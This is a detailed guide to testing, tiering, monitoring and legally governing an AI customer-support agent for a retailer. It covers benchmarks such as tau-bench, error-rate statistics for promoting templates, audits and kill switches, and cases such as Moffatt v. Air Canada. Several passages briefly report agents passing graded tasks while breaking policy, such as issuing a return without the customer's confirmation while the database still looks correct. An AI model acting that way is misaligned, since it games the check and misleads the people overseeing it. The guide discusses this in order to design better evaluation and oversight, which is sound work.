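A change that fixes some old tickets can break others, so each replay should count both the tickets fixed and the tickets broken. Wu and colleagues do this with their support bot. In one early series of replays, small edits to the prompt raised the share of conversations handled entirely correctly from 79.0% to 83.5%. They held back another 200 conversations for later tests, since a prompt adjusted repeatedly to the same tickets may work only on those tickets. On these 200 conversations, one version of the bot got 612 of 632 turns right, or 96.8%, but got every turn right in only 181 conversations.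 The retailer should score whole conversations as well as turns, because customers experience the whole conversation.

The silent run reveals faults that testing on old tickets can't, such as a courier's system that responds too slowly. When the agent and an employee disagree, someone has to decide who was right, because employees make mistakes too.

Once staff start sending the drafts, their edits are useful evidence of the drafts' quality. Langfuse sorts edits into changes of tone, corrections and additions of missing information, and only the last two suggest that the draft was wrong. Langfuse also suggests automating only the categories that have passed this stage. The retailer does this template by template.

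The retailer should start automatic sending with a random 10% of eligible customers, so that it can compare them with customers whom staff answered. Wu and colleagues reviewed 1,508 live conversations each from their new bot and the old one, but the customers had arrived by different routes, so some of the new bot's 10.5-point advantage could have come from easier questions.

### How simulated customers work

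In a replayed conversation, the customer's messages stay the same whatever the agent says. If the agent asks for a photo and the employee hadn't, the customer's next recorded message won't contain one. A simulated customer can respond to what the agent says.

*τ-bench* runs each test as follows:

1. Besides the policy and the database, the designers write hidden instructions for the customer. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The instructions leave only one correct outcome under the policy.
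2. A language model plays the customer. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.
3. When the conversation ends, software compares the final database with the correct one. It also checks that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as the amounts she could save.
4. The test runs again several times, because both models may word things differently each time.

Pass^k is the chance that the agent succeeds in all *k* trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on one trial, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

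### The latest scores

Leading models now routinely exceed 80% on one trial of the older retail, airline and telecom tests, according to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since added a harder banking test in which the agent must search 698 company documents for the relevant policies. The average task needs information from about 19 of them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that software with fixed rules, rather than a language model, grades all but one of the banking test's 97 tasks.

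| Source of banking result | Best model | One trial | All four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis leaderboard | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given |

On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 score less than a point behind Qwen3.8 Max. The newest models may be missing because Artificial Analysis removed the test from its main index in September 2026. Its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 business workflows, some in customer support. GPT-6 Astra completed 41.6% of the 657 workflows without breaking a rule, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 32.1%.

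GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the banking trials overall, and it passed all four trials on 20.6% of the tasks. If it had a 37.4% chance on every task, it would pass all four trials only about 2% of the time, so it must do some tasks reliably and fail others almost every time. That favours tiering, because the retailer can automate the reliable tasks and review the rest.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can build a support agent from a company's records. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulations, compared with 82.2% for a reference version written by experts. The AI systems tested their agents on cases they had written themselves, so the tests repeated their misunderstandings. Human developers can make the same mistake, so whoever writes the retailer's templates shouldn't write all the tests.

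### What simulations leave out

An agent can pass a τ-bench task while breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues describe an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation but still leaves the database looking correct. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) adds checks for forbidden actions and for unrelated changes to the database. The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, according to its announcement of *τ³-Bench*.

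Real customers behave differently from simulated ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had always failed, and only 39.0% of the time where simulated customers had succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well, so chance explains some of the mismatch.

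The agent also succeeded less often on tasks attempted by speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than on those attempted by American speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The retailer should therefore check its error rates for different groups of real customers, since an average from simulated customers could hide such a gap.

Tests need to measure both the agent's success rate and the safety of its actions, because neither implies the other. Yang and colleagues measured both on simulated retail tasks. When they had the small model GPT-OSS-20B hold back if unsure, the share of its changes that were correct rose from 83.2% to 89.0%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 38.0% to 14.3%. The retailer can accept some of that loss, because a held action goes to a person. These tests don't include the retailer's reviewers or gateway, so they can't be used to estimate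 how often its system would send something wrong.

### A rule for promoting templates

The retailer promotes a template to the automatic tier when graders have checked 600 randomly chosen cases and found no errors. All 600 must use the current template and model and be cases the gateway would have sent automatically.

The number comes from a short calculation. If 1% of actions were wrong, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean run of 300 therefore supports an error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Halving the limit to 0.5% doubles the number needed. In general, *n* clean cases support a limit of about 3/*n*. Errors raise the requirement:

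| Errors found | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Cases needed for a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 | 475 | 950 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 |

The test is strict enough that a template with a true error rate of 0.1% would have only a 55% chance of getting through 600 cases without an error. Allowing one error in 950 cases raises that chance to 75%, but the retailer must choose the plan beforehand. If it started with 600 and extended the test to 950 only after finding an error, a template with a 0.5% error rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Repeated extensions would raise that further. Even with a fixed plan, if the retailer tested 40 templates, all at the 0.5% limit, about two would pass by luck.

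Rare requests take a long time to test. At 26 requests a day, the 41st template would need 23 days to collect 600 cases. Grading them at three minutes each would take 30 hours and cost $750, which is small compared with the $15,000 a year the template saves. An account closure that could cost $2,000 needs a much lower error limit, about 0.17%, and so about 1,800 clean cases. At five closures a day, that would take almost a year, so the retailer would do better to keep closures in the review tier.

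The cases should also cover ordinary variation. Six hundred late-parcel refunds from one snowy week would say little about the rest of the year.

### Why approvals aren't enough

Approvals and corrections from the review queue shouldn't count toward the 600 cases, because an approval shows only that the reviewer didn't object. Suppose 4% of a template's actions are wrong and reviewers catch 13.6% of the errors, the share that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment. Of 600 actions, 24 would be wrong, but reviewers would correct only about three, so the template would appear to have an error rate of 0.5%. Careless reviewing would make the template look ready for promotion, and moving it to the automatic tier would remove even that weak check.

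Independent graders should work outside the queue, with no customer waiting and no target for cases per hour. They should read the customer's message and the records, write down the right action, and only then see what the agent proposed. They shouldn't know whether a reviewer approved it. When two graders disagree, the template's owner can settle the case.

Graders miss some errors. If they catch 90% of them and find none in 600 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.56% instead of 0.5%. A language model can grade far more cases cheaply, but staff must first compare its grades with their own on a sample. It may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model.

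### Monitoring after launch

No single measure is enough once the agent is live:

| Measure | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sends found by random audit | The automatic tier has become more or less accurate | Rare errors and sudden faults |
| Reviewers' edit rate | Drafts have become better or worse | A falling rate may mean tired reviewers |
| Share of requests queued | A rise suggests a new problem; a fall may mean that the agent is forcing novel requests into templates | Errors that don't change the share |
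| Complaints | Customers have noticed a fault | People who were overpaid, or who gave up |
| Reopened cases | An earlier answer didn't solve the problem | Customers who went to a competitor |

Only the audit gives a fair estimate of the wrong-send rate, because software picks its cases at random. Graders check 2% of the 4,500 daily sends, or 90 a day. If 0.5% of sends are wrong, they find about one error every two days.

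That is too few to detect a change quickly. If the error rate doubled to 1%, graders would expect to find about 25 errors over four weeks instead of 13. An alarm set at 20 errors would go off falsely in about 3% of normal four-week periods and would detect the doubling about 87% of the time. But by then another 630 wrong sends would have caused about $50,000 of harm. Auditing 10% would give the same evidence in about six days, but grading would cost roughly $560 a day instead of $110.

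Auditing some templates more heavily than others takes less work. At a 2% audit rate, graders would see only about one send every two days from a template with 26 requests a day. The retailer could check all of a new template's first 200 sends and a larger share of those that pay out money, but few that send tracking links. It must then weight the results by each template's volume to estimate the overall rate.

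Between audits, automated checks that run on every conversation may catch a sudden fault within minutes. Langfuse uses a model to flag conversations in which the customer repeats a question or asks for a human. Another check flags replies that reveal someone else's data or promise a refund. The error counts from these checks aren't a substitute for the audit.

### Demoting and stopping templates

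Promotion should be slow and demotion fast. For a template that handles 100 requests a day, an unnecessary demotion costs about $160 a day, whereas a faulty template could send 100 wrong messages. The retailer moves a template back to review when:

- it sends one customer's data to another or pays the wrong person, even once;
- two customers receive the same wrong answer;
- graders find errors at a rate clearly above its limit;
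- its refunds or volume exceed their hourly cap;
- someone posts a trick for abusing it;
- the policy, a record it relies on, or the model changes;
- it reaches its expiry date without renewal.

A single minor error isn't on the list, because the automatic tier makes such errors every day even at a 0.5% error rate. A model upgrade affects every template at once, so the retailer should replay old tickets and run the new model silently before switching. Otherwise it would have to review all 4,500 templated requests a day until each template had passed again.

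The gateway also needs an off switch for each template, which it checks immediately before every send. Anyone on shift should be able to turn a template off without a software release or the owner's permission, but only the owner and a second person together can turn it back on. Actions already waiting to go out move to the review queue. If the template is heavily used, the supervisor must also add reviewers or send holding messages, since the queue has little room for another 60 cases an hour. Staff then use the log to find every customer who received the faulty message and send them a correction.

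### The pressure to automate too much

Managers often judge a support bot by the share of cases it closes without staff. This share is easy to measure, but it may not distinguish customers who gave up from those who got an answer. It also rewards moving actions to the automatic tier too early.

Suppose the retailer's support manager moves 300 novel requests a day to the automatic tier without testing them. The share handled automatically rises from 75% to 80%, and the retailer saves $600 a day in review and delay costs. But 24 of the replies each day are wrong. If reviewers would have caught 60% of those, the extra harm is $1,152 a day, for a net loss of $552 a day. The saving appears in the next report, but the harm is harder to see because it is spread across refunds, complaints and lost customers.

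Klarna, the payments company, shows how attractive early figures can be. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and solved problems in under two minutes, down from 11. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

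None of these figures is an audited error rate, and an average satisfaction score can hide poor service to a minority of customers. If 95% of customers rated a bot 4.4 out of five and the other 5% rated it 1, its average would be 4.23, slightly higher than staff who scored 4.2 with everyone.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible, remote support work so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna's change of course is better evidence against judging support mainly by cost than against automation.

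Whenever the retailer reports the share of cases closed without staff, it should also report the audited rate of wrong sends and the share of cases reopened. The person who approves promotions between tiers shouldn't have a bonus or target that depends on the share of cases closed without staff.

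## Legal duties on automated messages and human review

The retailer decides how many errors to accept before it promotes a template. A customer affected by one of those errors may still have a legal claim, and some laws require a person to take part in a decision or to be available to customers. The rules vary by country and industry, so each company needs legal advice on its own situation.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

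Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but its answer linked to a page stating that nobody could apply after travelling. Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

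Months of emails followed. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words". The airline said it had noted the problem so it could update the bot, but it didn't refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

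Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The bot's statement was wrong or misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.
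5. Moffatt lost money as a result, having booked a last-minute trip they would not have taken at full fare.

He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

The decision has little weight as a precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Mondaq, and Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court. No lawyer argued the case for either side, as Moffatt was self-represented and an employee appeared for the airline. Air Canada didn't explain how its bot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline and how much checking counts as reasonable care.

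The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may well have been prewritten. Rivers's reasoning would be the same either way, which suggests that a company is as responsible for a template as for a reply that a model composes. A wrong template is more expensive than a wrong free-text reply, because everyone who relies on it may have the same claim. But the company can more easily show that it took care over a template, by pointing to its owner, expiry date and link to the current policy record. For a free-text reply, the main evidence of care would be the human review.

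A link to the full policy wouldn't excuse a wrong reply, since Air Canada's bot had included one. The last two parts of the test do give companies some protection. A customer who tricked the retailer's bot into promising her a free lamp would struggle to show that she reasonably relied on the promise.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The retailer is the provider if it builds its own bot and runs it under its own name, but the vendor is the provider if the retailer buys a finished bot and uses it unchanged.

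According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies someone else's system, for example with new training data, and then launches it under its own name also becomes a provider. A company based outside the EU is also covered if people in the EU use the system's output. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

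The notice must be clear and accessible, and must appear no later than the first interaction. A provider can leave it out if the use of AI is obvious, but the retailer shouldn't count on that exception. Most consumers in Twilio's survey failed to identify an AI agent, and a bot that signs its emails with a human name, as Cursor's did, is even harder to recognise.

This duty has no exception for drafts that a person has approved. Under a separate rule in the Act, AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. That exemption doesn't cover a private reply about a cracked mug. The retailer's opening notice about staff reading the chat should therefore also say that the customer is talking to an AI system and that staff may answer some questions themselves.

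The Act doesn't require a review queue for an ordinary support bot, because its human-oversight rules, in Article 14, cover only high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can have credit. If the retailer let its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that part of the system could be high-risk even though the rest is not.

### Decisions that need a person

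The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more likely to affect the tiers. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

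Refunding a $6 delivery charge doesn't affect anyone significantly, but closing an account with a lot of store credit or refusing to let someone pay in instalments might.

Refusals are more likely than approvals to raise problems under Article 22. In the review tier, a person decides whether to refuse a request, but nobody reviews a blocked action. If the retailer blocked every request to reopen an account that its software had flagged for fraud, the block could itself be a solely automated decision, even though the retailer added it as a safety measure.

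A decision can legally count as automated even when a person takes the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use when deciding whether to lend to someone. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow might itself count as the decision to close an account.

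Europe's data protection authorities have also issued non-binding guidance on human involvement. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so a token approval isn't enough. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have trouble meeting that standard. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so companies should check the text in force.

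### The right to reach a person

Spain's customer-service law, Ley 10/2025, took effect on 28 December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026). It covers providers of basic services, such as electricity, passenger transport, post and banking, whatever their size. It also covers large companies, for which Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* lists thresholds of 250 employees, €50 million in annual turnover and €43 million in assets. Human attention is mandatory, according to Kiwa's summary. Where an industry has its own rules, those rules take precedence, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025).

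The review tier probably doesn't meet a legal requirement to let customers talk to a person, because the reviewer checks the AI's draft but doesn't talk to the customer. If the law covers the retailer, the retailer needs a template for "I want to speak to a person" that starts the handover at once, since holding the request for review would only delay it.

If 2% of the 4,500 customers who get templated replies each day asked for a person, the retailer would have to staff nine handovers an hour. At 4.7 minutes each, the active time that staff spent per chat at Alibaba, the handovers would take up almost half the spare time of the retailer's nine reviewers.

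### How US brokers tier their messages

American brokers have tiered their messages since long before language models. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers (firms that buy and sell securities for customers or themselves), divides written messages into three categories in FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*:

| Category | Who receives it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor, approves it before use |
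| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm sets risk-based procedures and needn't review every message before it goes out |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm sets its own written review procedures |

Retail communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products don't need a principal's approval before they go out, and neither do posts on interactive online forums. The firm can supervise both the way it supervises correspondence. A firm that lets correspondence go out unread must train its staff in the procedures, keep records of the training, and check afterwards that staff follow the procedures. The ban on false or misleading claims applies to every category.

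These rules bind member firms. FINRA's FAQ now includes guidance on AI. A chatbot's messages may fall into any of the three categories, depending on the type and number of recipients. Firms are responsible for what they send, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

The resemblance to the retailer's system is closest when a firm reuses wording. Once a principal approves a promotional message, the firm can send it to thousands of clients. FINRA's filing rules also treat parts of a template somewhat like slots. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, but they needn't file a new version of a filed template if only the statistics or some routine factual descriptions have changed. This exemption doesn't remove the need for a principal's approval.

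Under FINRA's rule, a broker's reply to a client's strange question is correspondence and may go out without prior review, whereas the retailer's gateway would hold it. The rule depends mainly on the size of the audience and on whether the message promotes something. That is reasonable when a trained employee writes one letter, since a mistake reaches one client. But a model can give hundreds of clients the same false answer in an afternoon, worded slightly differently each time, and it is hard to say whether those answers count as hundreds of letters or one retail communication. The 25-person limit is also very low for software. The retailer's 41st template, at 26 requests a day, could pass it on its first day.

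FINRA's figures suggest that many faults get past approval by a qualified person. A principal must approve a message before the firm files it. Yet FINRA (2026) found faults in 10% of the 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use between 2023 and 2025, and in 24% of the 4,501 that they had to file before first use. Among first-year filings by new firms, the share was about 69%. Some of the faults were only technical, and the count leaves out drafts that principals rejected, so these figures don't measure how often principals catch faults, but they are still high for messages that a qualified supervisor had approved.

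In July 2026, FINRA proposed dropping the general requirement for approval before use, partly because it is difficult to apply to AI-written messages that firms produce quickly and in large numbers. Each firm would decide which categories need prior approval, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the writer's qualifications and any history of problems. Another factor is the firm's familiarity with the product, which is similar to the retailer's test of novelty. Firms would have to keep evidence that they had followed their procedures.

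Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September. It isn't in force, and Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* explains that it would need a separate filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the SEC's approval. On 15 October 2026, the SEC approved a different change to Rule 2210, on projections of investment performance, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*.

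### Actions to keep out of the automatic tier

Few of the retailer's 40 templates would have to leave the automatic tier for legal reasons. Tracking links, address changes and small refunds can stay if the retailer accepts responsibility for any errors. Account closures and credit refusals should go to a person unless a lawyer has confirmed that an exception in Article 22 applies. Even then, the customer needs a way to contest the decision. A broker would also have to keep promotional wording out of the automatic tier until a principal had approved it.

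The retailer may have to prove that its reviews were real. An audit log entry for a click on "approve" doesn't prove that the reviewer read the draft, so the log should also record what was on the reviewer's screen and how long the draft was open. A five-second review of an account closure would look inadequate. The retailer should also keep training records and a written statement that reviewers may overrule the agent. For each template, it could follow FINRA's list for retail communications and record the text, the dates of first and last use, who approved it and when.

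The number of proposals that reviewers overturn shows less than it seems to about how well they catch errors. If 0.5% of proposed closures are wrong, there is about a 37% chance that a run of 200 contains no errors, so even a perfect reviewer might have overturned none of them. Planting errors among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch gives more convincing evidence.
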